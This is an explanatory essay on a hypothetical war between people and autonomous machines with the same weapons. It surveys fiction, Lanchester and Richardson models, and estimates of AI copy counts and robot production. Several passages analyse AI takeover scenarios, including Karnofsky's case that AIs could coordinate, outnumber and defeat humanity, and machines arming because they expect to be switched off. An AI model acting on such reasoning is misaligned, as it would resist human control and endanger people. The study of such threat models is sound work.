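# War and arms races between humans and machines that have the same weapons

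## What a war between people and equally armed machines would mean

A war between people and machines is a hypothetical conflict in which people fight autonomous machines that pursue their own goals. In much writing on the subject, the machines have an enormous advantage, such as an intelligence far above ours or a weapon nobody has thought of. In a plainer version, they have roughly human abilities and the weapons people already have, including guns, explosives and perhaps nuclear bombs.

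If both sides have the same weapons, it isn't obvious that anything changes when one side is made up of machines. People have used these weapons against each other for generations, and a rifle does the same damage whoever fires it. Would the balance of military power be different if autonomous machines acting on their own account (the machine side) fought the people who oppose them (the human side)? If so, which differences between the fighters would matter, and whom would they favour?

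No war of this kind has happened, and academic work on it is new. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which he describes as the first careful analysis of the possibility, defines war as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal. This definition includes civil wars, which Goldstein notes account for most wars and most war casualties today. Machines inside existing states might fight as one population group against another, perhaps as guerrillas, without a government of their own.

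### Three conflicts with the same robots

People use "robot war" to mean three quite different conflicts. Robots shoot people in all three, so it is easy to mistake news about one for evidence about another. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whose purpose the shooting serves.

States may fight each other with robots. In *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (Scientific American, 2020), the roboticist Noel Sharkey imagines a case in 2040 in which a sensor fault makes an autonomous tank on Russia's border shoot down an airliner. NATO's autonomous weapons respond within about ten seconds, and 22 minutes after the accident swarms of tanks are close to Helsinki, Kyiv and four other capitals. Jamming has cut every link to the weapons, so the leaders on both sides can't recall them. The machines are out of control, but each fleet is still fighting another state's fleet, as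 a state built it to do, rather than fighting humanity.

A few people may use robots against everyone else. The enemy in such a conflict is still human, has human ambitions and can be killed. Dictators and coup leaders have always needed many others to obey them, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. A robot that reliably follows its owner's orders removes that obstacle. Sharkey points out that one person can launch a swarm of hundreds or even thousands of armed drones.

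Machines may also fight people for their own goals, with no human owner who could call them off. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, observes that many people instinctively picture human misuse when they hear that AI is dangerous, and find the idea of AI itself going to war comical. The question about equal weapons concerns this kind of war. However, most of the available evidence comes from states at war and from weapons under human command, because those already exist. Evidence about hardware applies fairly well, since a tracked robot sinks into the same mud whoever set its goal, but evidence about loyalty, fear and surrender applies poorly.

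One of these conflicts can also turn into another. If an army builds a hundred thousand armed robots to fight a neighbour, whoever or whatever later controls the robots can use them in a different conflict.

### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Scientific American places Israel's Harpy drone on the borderline. It cruises over an area, detects radar signals, classifies their source as friend or foe, and dives onto the enemy radar. With a remote-controlled weapon, a person steers and fires from a distance, as the pilot of a small attack drone does over a video link. If someone jams the radio, the remote-controlled weapon loses its operator, while an autonomous one carries on and nobody can stop it. A drone that flies a long way without a crew isn't necessarily autonomous. The 18 drones that struck Saudi oil facilities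 in September 2019 apparently flew to coordinates that people had programmed.

None of these weapons has war aims. Sharkey stresses that they are computer-controlled tanks, planes, ships and submarines, and do not resemble a conspiring humanoid. "Autonomous" therefore has two meanings in this subject. It can describe a weapon such as the Harpy, which selects a radar to attack, or the machine side of the hypothetical war, which would itself choose to go to war.

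Human-level AI can do roughly the same range of intellectual work as people, without far surpassing them. Cold Takes describes a system with no body that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and Goldstein's "human-level power" covers a similar range. Such a system could plan a supply convoy, write the routing software and negotiate with the fuel company, but it would need robots or willing people to load the trucks.

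Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They differ in whether they damage machines as well as people. A single nuclear warhead can destroy the centre of a city, while a nerve agent can kill a tank's crew and leave the tank in working order.

The balance of power is how the ability to win or deter a war is divided between the parties. If two neighbouring countries own a hundred tanks each and one buys another hundred, the balance shifts even without any fighting. People who use the phrase in debates about AI often hope that if many companies and governments have AI, they will hold each other in check. Karnofsky grants that this is a reasonable answer to many frightening scenarios about new weapons. He thinks it fails here because AIs with goals unlike ours might coordinate with each other no matter who owns them, and then only the total strength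 of AIs against people would matter.

In an arms race, each side acquires weapons in response to the other. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis (2001) expected an arms race between the United States and China because he thought neither defence ministry could risk letting the other build the more intelligent soldier robots.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. For example, a government might leave a weak neighbour alone because the neighbour's ally would bomb its ports. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first nuclear attack. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles provide this ability because an attacker can't count on finding them all at once. If a country lacks a second strike, its enemy may hope to disarm it with one attack, and the country itself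 has a reason to fire early. Deterrence and second strikes both depend on planners knowing what the opponent would hate to lose, and they may not know this about a machine.

### Why the weapons start out equal

Assuming that both sides have the same weapons rules out superintelligence and unknown inventions, so any advantage that remains must come from the fighters themselves. Karnofsky first recaps the older case for worry, in which an AI has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers": it breaks into computers across the world, manipulates people at will and invents weapons that overwhelm every army. An AI that could do all this would win a war almost by definition. Goldstein leaves out far stronger machines for a related reason. As the gap in power grows, what the stronger side loses by fighting shrinks towards nothing, and strategic models don't apply to such a one-sided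 conflict, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an anthill.

"Equally armed" means that both sides can get the same kinds of weapons at the outset, such as rifles, shells and perhaps warheads. One side may still be able to replace its weapons faster a year later, and the same shell may do more harm to one side than to the other.

People and machines with the same weapons would still differ in six ways. The first is how quickly each side can add or replace fighters. A soldier takes about eighteen years to grow up, while software can be copied in the time it takes to transfer a file, though a robot body still has to be built in a factory. Karnofsky's argument that machines could outnumber people starts from this difference. Second, people are vulnerable to infection and poison gas, and machines to burnt-out circuits. Third, people need food and clean water, while machines need electricity,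 chips and spare parts. Fourth, coordination may differ. Human armies suffer from panic, rivalry and desertion, and copies of one AI might not, but *Some Thoughts on AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a critical reply to Karnofsky, rightly notes that he assumes fluid coordination across the whole AI population. The fifth difference, speed, is easier to document. A US Army acquisitions officer quoted in Scientific American admitted that a targeting system for tanks was a lot faster than he was. Finally, people could lose their children and cities, whereas a machine with a copy stored elsewhere might lose only a body.

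One objection is that no human-level stage will last long enough to matter. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger from superintelligence, argues that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. A commenter replied that AIs about as good as people at broad skills might exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, and that the weaker systems would already have changed the world by the time the stronger ones arrived. The objection weakens the equal-weapons war as a forecast, but it matters less when the scenario is used to isolate causes, because the scenario then only has to be coherent. Even so, the mix of skills is relevant, since a machine side that is "human-level" on average could aim far better than any soldier and still be very bad at repairing a gearbox in the rain.

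### Butler, Čapek and de Garis

Samuel Butler considered war between people and machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that appeared in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection, and concludes that people are creating their own successors. He expects these successors to keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, rather than attack us, because they depend on us to feed them, repair them and produce their young. If mankind died out, they would be at least as badly off as we would be without our animals. He nonetheless ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

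The machines in Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" have no weapons, so the war he proposes would consist of people destroying machines that can't fight back. His remark that machines depend on people has held up better than that proposal. A machine side that still needs human miners, electricians and chip makers can't kill them without losing the work it depends on, even if it fights well.

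Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), written in Czech in 1920, introduced the word "robot". It shows armed Robots in all three conflicts, each growing out of the last. American workers smash the Robots that have taken their jobs, and people give the Robots firearms to suppress the workers. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers, and many wars follow. In Madrid, Robot infantry fires on a rebellious crowd and leaves nine thousand dead and wounded. Finally, a Robot organisation proclaims man the enemy and orders the killing of all mankind. The rebels have little need to invent or build weapons, because they seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships.

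Čapek also anticipates several of the differences between the sides. The Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The factory's managers have the only written account of how to make Robots and plan to trade it for their lives, until they learn that one manager's wife burnt it that morning. One of the managers also had a longer-term plan to build separate national factories, whose Robots would speak different languages and hate each other, so that they could never combine. The Robots win the war but can't replace themselves. Eight million of them die within a year, and the survivors expect to be gone within twenty years. The play doesn't cover differences in vulnerability, because Čapek's Robots are made from synthetic living matter and an electrified fence kills them just as it kills a manager.

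De Garis, who built artificial brains for a living, set out his version in an essay he wrote in 1989, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, and expanded it into the 2001 manuscript and a 2005 book. An "artilect", or artificial intellect, is a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. In his later summary of *The Artilect War*, the war breaks out between two groups of people. The Cosmists want to build artilects, and the Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the human species. The Terrans must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would have no chance, but the Cosmists can read the Terrans' arguments and arm in advance.

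De Garis's scenario is not a war between people and equally armed machines, because the fighters are human and the machines they are fighting over are godlike. His forecast of billions of dead is also weak, because he extends a curve of war deaths from the Napoleonic wars through the two world wars into the late 21st century, and three past wars are too few to support it. His account of timing is more useful. A side that expects to be far weaker later has a reason to attack now, and this applies to ordinary states as well as to the Terrans, the people in his scenario who oppose building the machines.

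### Evidence about a war that has never happened

Mathematical models of combat can show how far numbers make up for quality, but they need the rates at which each side destroys the other, and nobody has measured those rates for a machine side. The outcome may be hard to predict even in principle when secret algorithms interact. In 2011, according to Scientific American, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and within a week raised the price of a book that usually sold for about $50 to more than $23 million. Those programs were simple, while combat software would be much more complex and both armies would keep it secret.

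Bargaining theory explains why two parties fight when both would gain from a deal. It grew out of the study of wars between human governments, and it applies to machines only if they weigh their likely losses and their chances of winning in a recognisable way.

Results from physical weapons tests carry over best to a war between people and machines, because blast and radiation act on matter regardless of motive. These results are limited by the age of the tests and the designs tested, since a circuit that failed in the past may differ greatly from one that a careful opponent has since shielded. Scenario studies are good at showing what a plan of attack would require and where it could fail, but they depend on starting assumptions that their writers choose, and they don't establish how likely a coherent scenario is.

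Crisis exercises and simulations record actual choices by people and AI models, but nobody dies in them, and a language model playing a president has nothing at stake comparable to a machine side's survival. The robot assaults in Ukraine involve real fire, mud and jamming, but people plan them and repair the robots afterwards. They are therefore much better evidence of what armed robots do for a human army than of how robots would manage without one.

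State policies on who may fire a weapon bind only the armies that adopt them, and machines at war with people would not seek human approval before firing. But these policies can show how many weapons can already fire on a computer's decision, and therefore how many the machines might take over without building their own.

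## What mathematical models of combat and arms races predict

Two armies with the same weapons can still differ in how many fighters they have and in how quickly each fighter destroys the enemy. In 1914 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out how these two advantages trade off. A few years later Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, published a similar pair of equations for how two rivals arm in response to each other. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) traces two traditions back to these men, modelling to win wars and modelling to stop them. Both sets of equations contain only quantities and rates, so either side can be made up of machines.

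### Lanchester's square law

Suppose x soldiers fight y machines in the open, where everyone can see and shoot at the enemy. Each soldier destroys a machines a day on average, and each machine kills b soldiers a day. Then

dx/dt = −by

dy/dt = −ax

Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. If x soldiers of quality a fight y machines of quality b, dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that ax² − by² stays constant throughout the battle. The machines run out first if that value is positive, and the soldiers do if it is negative. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls ax² and by² the fighting strengths of the two sides. Doubling the quality of every fighter doubles a side's strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it, because extra fighters both add firepower and give the enemy more targets to destroy.

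Suppose a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, so that each machine is twice as effective as a soldier. A thousand soldiers have a strength of 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000, and 700 machines have 0.02 × 700² = 9,800. The soldiers win, but it takes them about 187 days and only about 141 of them survive. With 720 machines, the machines' strength rises to 10,368, and they win with about 136 left. The break-even point is 707 machines, so being twice as effective makes up for being outnumbered by only about 1.4 to 1.

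Under the same law, splitting up greatly weakens a force. If the 700 machines caught the thousand soldiers in two groups of 500, one after the other, they would beat the first group with about 490 machines left and narrowly lose to the second. About 100 soldiers would survive, compared with about 714 if they had fought together. The side that coordinates better therefore has an advantage.

MacKay extends the law to mixed forces, whose strength is their average quality times the square of their total number, provided the enemy spreads its fire evenly. The 700 machines that lost could therefore win by adding 100 unarmed decoys. Their average quality would fall from 0.02 to 0.0175, but their number would rise to 800 and their strength to 11,200. People could do the same with dummy tanks, so decoys favor the side that is harder to fool.

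### What a steady supply of replacements does

So far nobody new has joined the battle. If r new machines arrive each day, the second equation becomes dy/dt = −ax + r, which is the same as −a(x − r/a). The first r/a soldiers do no more than cancel out the arrivals, and the constant becomes

a(x − r/a)² − by²

With a = 0.01, adding one machine a day has the same effect as having 100 fewer soldiers. The thousand soldiers now fight as if they were 900. Their strength is 8,100 against the machines' 9,800, so they lose. The machines fall to about 292 by the time 100 soldiers remain. After that, the soldiers destroy less than one machine a day, so the machine force grows again and reaches 300 as the last soldier dies. To win, people would have needed about 1,090 soldiers, compared with 990 if no machines were added.

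People can send replacements too. One new soldier a day offsets the losses inflicted by 1/b = 50 machines. If each side gets one replacement a day, the machines still win, with 200 left, because a new machine is worth more than a new soldier. The human side would need about 1.3 recruits a day to break even.

A supply of only one machine a day decides a close battle involving an army of 700. In a long war of attrition, the supply rate may therefore matter more than the army's initial size. However, the equation assumes that the supply rate stays the same regardless of how the war is going. To maintain that rate, the machine side would need its factories and the roads from them to survive. How fast anyone can build robots is also an empirical question.

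### When quality counts for more than numbers

The square law applies to aimed fire. Artillery often fires into an area without seeing its targets, and the number of hits then also depends on how many enemies are there. Both sides' losses are proportional to xy, and ax − by stays constant, where a and b now measure hits per shooter per target. Under this linear law, 500 machines that are twice as effective match a thousand soldiers, and 700 machines win with 200 left. Lanchester thought that hand-to-hand fighting also followed a linear law, because extra men at the back can't reach anyone.

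Hiding therefore changes what the models predict. MacKay gives the example of tanks or guns at the edge of a wood, which can aim at an enemy who can only fire back blindly. People who know the ground might keep this advantage over machines for a long time, though machines with good enough sensors might end it.

A very large force can also lose the benefit of its numbers under aimed fire. MacKay considers a few very effective units against many weak ones. The few find targets everywhere, while most of the larger force can't get into a position to shoot. The early stages of the battle then follow the linear law, and the smaller force can win a phase it would lose under the square law. This could help a few excellent robots against a large army, or a few well-armed soldiers against many cheap drones.

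In a general version of these laws, a force's strength is its quality times its numbers raised to a power n, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. Numbers count for more than quality when n is above 1. M. Osipov, who developed his own version of the theory in 1915, proposed 3/2 for large battles. MacKay also reports that Hartley's analysis of many battles implies n = 0.7. The number of machines needed to match a human force therefore depends on n as well as on the machines' quality. If each machine is twice as effective as a soldier, matching a thousand soldiers takes 707 machines with n = 2, about 630 with n = 3/2, and about 370 with n = 0.7.

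### How well the combat equations fit real battles

The strongest evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima. In 1954 Engel compared the law with daily records of US troops on the island and found a good match. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 re-analysis in which the square law had an R² of 0.99, the logarithmic law 0.94 and the linear law 0.90. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.) The logarithmic law fit well even though it makes a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not the enemy's. Since all three laws fit well despite being incompatible, the battle provides little evidence for choosing between them.

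Lanchester's equations fit larger land battles less well. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes used daily data from Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, and the Ardennes, the German offensive of 1944. None of Lanchester's laws fitted well or consistently beat the others, and with suitable coefficients they all gave about the same result. Lucas and Dinges reanalyzed Kursk in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), counting only the troops who fought each day. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) collects the results of both studies.

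| Battle and data | Square law R² | Linear law R² | Logarithmic law R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, US troops | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Kursk, all forces | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, troops fighting that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, split into four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons weighted | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

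For the four phases of Kursk, using the average loss rate in each phase gave the same R² of 0.8 as the equations did. The fit came from knowing whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences or withdrawing, and the equations did not improve it.

Almost every analyst who has fitted Lanchester models to the Ardennes campaign has reached a different result. Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* used ten days of data and supported the linear law. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the entire campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

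Pincombe and colleagues found that losses at Kursk contradicted the square law. Under that law, Soviet losses relative to German losses should have risen when the Germans had relatively more men. Instead, they rose when the Soviets had relatively more men, with a correlation of 0.70. Daily Soviet losses closely tracked the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers (a correlation of 0.89), as a linear law would predict. But for most of the battle, the amount of ammunition fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so the number of soldiers was a poor measure of the number of shots. Robots that fire whenever they detect a target might fit the equations better than people do, at least until they run out of ammunition.

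### What the equations leave out

Terrain and tactics change the coefficients from day to day, so Liang and colleagues re-estimate those in their model as each day's figures come in. This may help a commander forecast tomorrow's losses, but it is no use for predicting a war that hasn't started. MacKay thinks the general version is also of little use for forecasting a particular battle, because its best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the gap between simulated and documented battles to random events, and chance could easily decide a contest as close as a thousand soldiers against 700 machines.

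Morale is a more serious omission here, because it may affect only one side. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, Lanchester did not think his equations applied to ground battles, and the military historian Trevor Dupuy objected that they ignore human behaviour. In the first worked example, the soldiers win after 86 per cent of them have died, but few real units would keep fighting that long. When half the soldiers are dead, about 339 machines are left. If the surviving soldiers surrender or run at that point and the machines carry on, the machines win a battle that the square law predicts people would win. But machines might also retreat to save hardware, and software that misreads a situation could give up a winning position. The equations have no term for surrender or retreat, so they can't predict which side would give up first.

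Recent work on drone swarms handles movement and range better. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates a red swarm that attacks a valuable target and a blue swarm that tries to intercept it. The red drones try to steer around the defenders, and every drone has a weapon with a given range and rate of fire. The simulation removes drones at random, with probabilities that depend on the distance between enemies. The aim is to work out the extent to which better weapons can replace extra drones. Lanchester studied the same trade-off, but in this simulation a drone contributes less to the fight when it is far from the enemy.

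These models still depend on invented loss rates. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) checks its calculations against many randomised simulations, but acknowledges that this doesn't validate its law of attrition. Experiments with real quadcopters have shown that defenders can herd an attacking swarm. However, a laboratory test in which software "kills" drones by switching them off at a chosen rate would only reproduce the assumed loss rate.

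### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lanchester's equations start when the shooting does. Richardson's describe the build-up beforehand. Let x be the human side's arms and y the machine side's:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The coefficient k measures how strongly people react to the machines' arms. The coefficient α measures how much less people want to pay for new arms as their stock grows, a restraint Richardson called fatigue. The constant g represents grievance, a standing reason to arm regardless of what the other side owns. The mach
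side's equivalents are l, β and h.

If the machines add one unit of arms, people eventually add k/α units in response. The machines answer each of those with l/β more, and so on. Each round is kl/(αβ) times the size of the last, so the rounds shrink and the race settles when αβ > kl.

If k = l = 0.4 and α = β = 0.5, with time in years, the race settles because αβ (0.25) is greater than kl (0.16). If both grievances equal 1, each side ends up with 10 units, five times what it would hold if it ignored the other. The race no longer settles if the machine side's restraint, β, falls to 0.32 or below. At β = 0.2, αβ is only 0.10, and both arsenals eventually grow by about 8 per cent a year, doubling roughly every nine years, even though the people's restraint, α, has not changed.

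### Which terms would differ for machines

The obvious candidate is fatigue. A machine side has no voters who want hospitals and pensions. Its restraint wouldn't be zero, though, because it needs electricity, chips and repairs, and robots that are fighting can't maintain power stations. But Smith points out that the same coefficient can also stand for bureaucratic inertia or for the speed at which a country adjusts towards the arsenal it wants. If β means speed of adjustment, a fast machine side would have a higher β, but this wouldn't make the race more stable, because its reaction l would rise by the same factor, and αβ and kl would grow together. In the basic model, speed affects how soon a race settles or grows without limit, but not which of the two happens.

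*Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a lag in decision-making to Richardson's model. Once the lag passes a critical length, the peaceful equilibrium becomes unstable, and the result is either a chronic arms race or a "powder keg", depending on the other parameters. In an arms race between humans and machines, the human lag could be the dangerous one, because machines might decide in seconds but people would still take months to pass a budget.

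Grievance doesn't appear in the stability condition. If the machine side's grievance, h, rose from 1 to 5 in the stable example, both sides would still settle, people at about 28 units and machines at about 32. Machines might hold no grudges and have a low h, but they might also expect people to switch them off, which is a standing reason to arm. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, redefined his variable as "threats minus co-operation", counting trade, travel and correspondence as co-operation. A machine side that buys its chips from people would look less threatening by this measure than one that makes its own.

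The number of parties may matter more than any of this. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair among them is stable. In the example above, two parties with k = 0.4 and α = 0.5 reach an equilibrium. If a third joins with the same coefficients, each party reacts to two rivals, so 2k = 0.8 exceeds α. Two rival human alliances and a machine side could therefore end up in a runaway arms race even if any two of them alone would not.

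The outcome also depends heavily on what each side reacts to. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) works out a variant in which each side responds to the other's latest escalation rather than its existing stock. The race then settles if both sides answer an increase with a smaller one, and a very restrained party can make up for an aggressive opponent. Under this variant, people would have some control over the outcome even if they couldn't change the machines.

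A machine side could also violate the model's assumptions about cost. Smith cites Brito and Intriligator, who argued that Richardson implicitly assumed constant or declining returns to scale. Returns would increase if the software for one robot soldier also ran a million others. When returns increase, the leading side pulls further ahead, and the weaker side has reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorist attacks.

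### How well Richardson's equations fit real arms races

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances before the First World War. He plotted the yearly growth in their combined spending against its level. If both alliances have the same coefficients, the points should lie on a straight line, and they did. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes his disbelief at the "marvelously good fit". The line crossed zero growth at £194 million, and spending in 1909 was £199 million. Richardson inferred that slightly more goodwill would have prevented the race, but he had only four data points, which is weak support for that conclusion.

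Smith observes that spending would also grow exponentially if an arms industry lobbied its own government, or if two countries were both reacting to a third. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly said to be in arms races and found that in most of them the two sides' spending was independent. Smith's review, written after decades of such work, finds limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their spending followed an action-reaction pattern between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. If a new kind of weapon can disrupt such a pattern, coefficients estimated from human rivalries probably wouldn't hold for a new kind of opponent such as machines.

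Beckmann and colleagues tested the equations on event data from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. One important prediction failed, and a large share of the runs in their separate simulations never stabilized. They concluded that the equations are of limited use for describing how conflicts escalate.

Richardson made limited claims for his arms race equations, which he described as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They do not include a decision to use force. Richardson tended to read endless growth in the model as war, but Smith remarks that it could just as well end in bankruptcy. The equations also have no term for a side that sees itself falling behind and attacks early.

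## Whether machines could outnumber and outproduce people

Under Lanchester's equations, a steady supply of replacements can matter more than an army's initial size. For machines, that supply depends on hardware as well as software. Software can be copied in minutes, whereas a soldier takes about eighteen years to grow up, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run. To fight, it also needs a weapon it can operate and someone or something to repair that weapon when it breaks.

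### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines that a company develops the first human-level AI in about 2036. Developing such a system costs far more than running it, much as Microsoft spent a fortune on Windows that anyone can now run on a cheap computer. Karnofsky adapts his figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors". He assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic sums that a chip performs) and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

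10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion.

He expects the number to grow from there. If each copy can do the work of a well-paid engineer or trader, the copies can earn money and rent more hardware, which might bring their population into the billions. They can also look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says this second process can sustain itself only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, who double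 the quality again, until they reach some other limit. Estimates from past research don't settle whether the return is that high.

This argument could hold even if AI were no cleverer than a capable person. It does depend on the two cost figures being roughly right, and they are several years old.

### How many copies today's chips could run

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰ FLOP is 2,000 times larger. The same division with the real training run gives only about 160,000 copies for a year, far fewer than the number of people in the US armed forces. But Epoch AI also finds that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growing at that pace from Grok 4, they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030. The price of computing would have to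 fall a great deal first. According to a critical reply to Karnofsky, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices.

A developer's hardware can also do much more in a year than a single training run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI could have run about 7 million AI workers. It divides the tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-5 produced, about 19 trillion a day, by the number that match a person's working day, which it estimates in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two gives the estimate of 7 million,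 with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Karnofsky's estimate of the computation needed to run each copy is fairly close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per worker per day, and one of Karnofsky's copies would use 2.9 × 10¹⁸ in eight hours. Most of the gap between 7 million and 300 million therefore comes from the amount of hardware. OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If all of them ran AI workers at the same rate, about 15 per H100, there would be about 230 million workers. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates, more informally, that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, which would make six eight-hour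 workers per chip and about 100 million in total.

| Hardware | Assumed cost of a worker | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2036 | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | about 300 million, day and night for a year |
| Largest known training run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | about 160,000, day and night for a year |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | GPT-5's tokens per working day | about 7 million, eight hours a day |
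| All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | 1/15 of an H100 | about 230 million, eight hours a day |
| All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | 1/6 of an H100 | about 100 million, eight hours a day |

A machine population in the hundreds of millions could run on existing chips, but it would need nearly all the AI chips in the world, which belong to many owners, and an AI that can do everything a person can do at a computer. The estimates for existing chips count only the tasks that AI models can already perform. Epoch AI points out that dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power would give only about 100,000 workers, so none of these totals is precise.

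The growth of computing capacity is easier to establish than its current level. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, which is far faster than the human population can grow.

### From copies to bodies

A copy of an AI model needs a robot body to carry a shell. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Fortune (2026) reports just over 13,000 in all of 2025. Shipments since the start of 2025 therefore amount to about one humanoid robot for every 200 of OpenAI's 7 million hypothetical workers.

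Chips are arriving much faster than robots. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At 15 AI workers per H100, those chips could run another 30 million workers, while robot makers were shipping around 11,000 humanoids a quarter.

It is unclear how many of these robots do useful work. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60 per cent went to entertainment, performance, data production and research, and 13 per cent to manufacturing, but TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent. A robot that dances in a shopping centre could perhaps count as either entertainment or commercial use. Neither breakdown is evidence that many humanoids could replace a combat engineer or a power-line crew today.

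Forecasts are much higher. TechNode reports projections of 60,000 robot shipments in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, and Fortune cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia of more than 1 million advanced robots a year by the early 2030s. Even at a million robots a year, it would take two or three years to match the personnel of the US armed forces, assuming no robots broke.

Breakdowns may matter more than output. With steady production, the number of working robots levels off at the weekly output multiplied by the number of weeks each robot lasts. At the 2026 rate of about 850 a week, factories would keep only about 850 robots in service if each lasted one week and nobody repaired it, but about 88,000 if each lasted two years. Combat would shorten those lifetimes, so a machine side that could repair its robots would gain as much as one that built many more factories.

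Machines can also fight with drones or guns on tracks, and factories already build small drones in far larger numbers than humanoid robots. Karnofsky expects businesses and armies to give AIs control of vehicles, robots and weapons because doing so is useful. The shortage of humanoid robots would therefore limit the machine side less in fighting than in the work that supports it, such as replacing a burnt-out transformer or clearing a blocked mine.

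### How fast robots could build robots

If robots could do all the work in a factory, they could build the missing robot bodies. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, with no new technology beyond the AI that runs it.

Binder's data come from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining it takes. Companion tables give the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He uses these figures to work out the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical study behind the estimate, explains that this is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if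 it reinvests everything it makes, after allowing for equipment that wears out.

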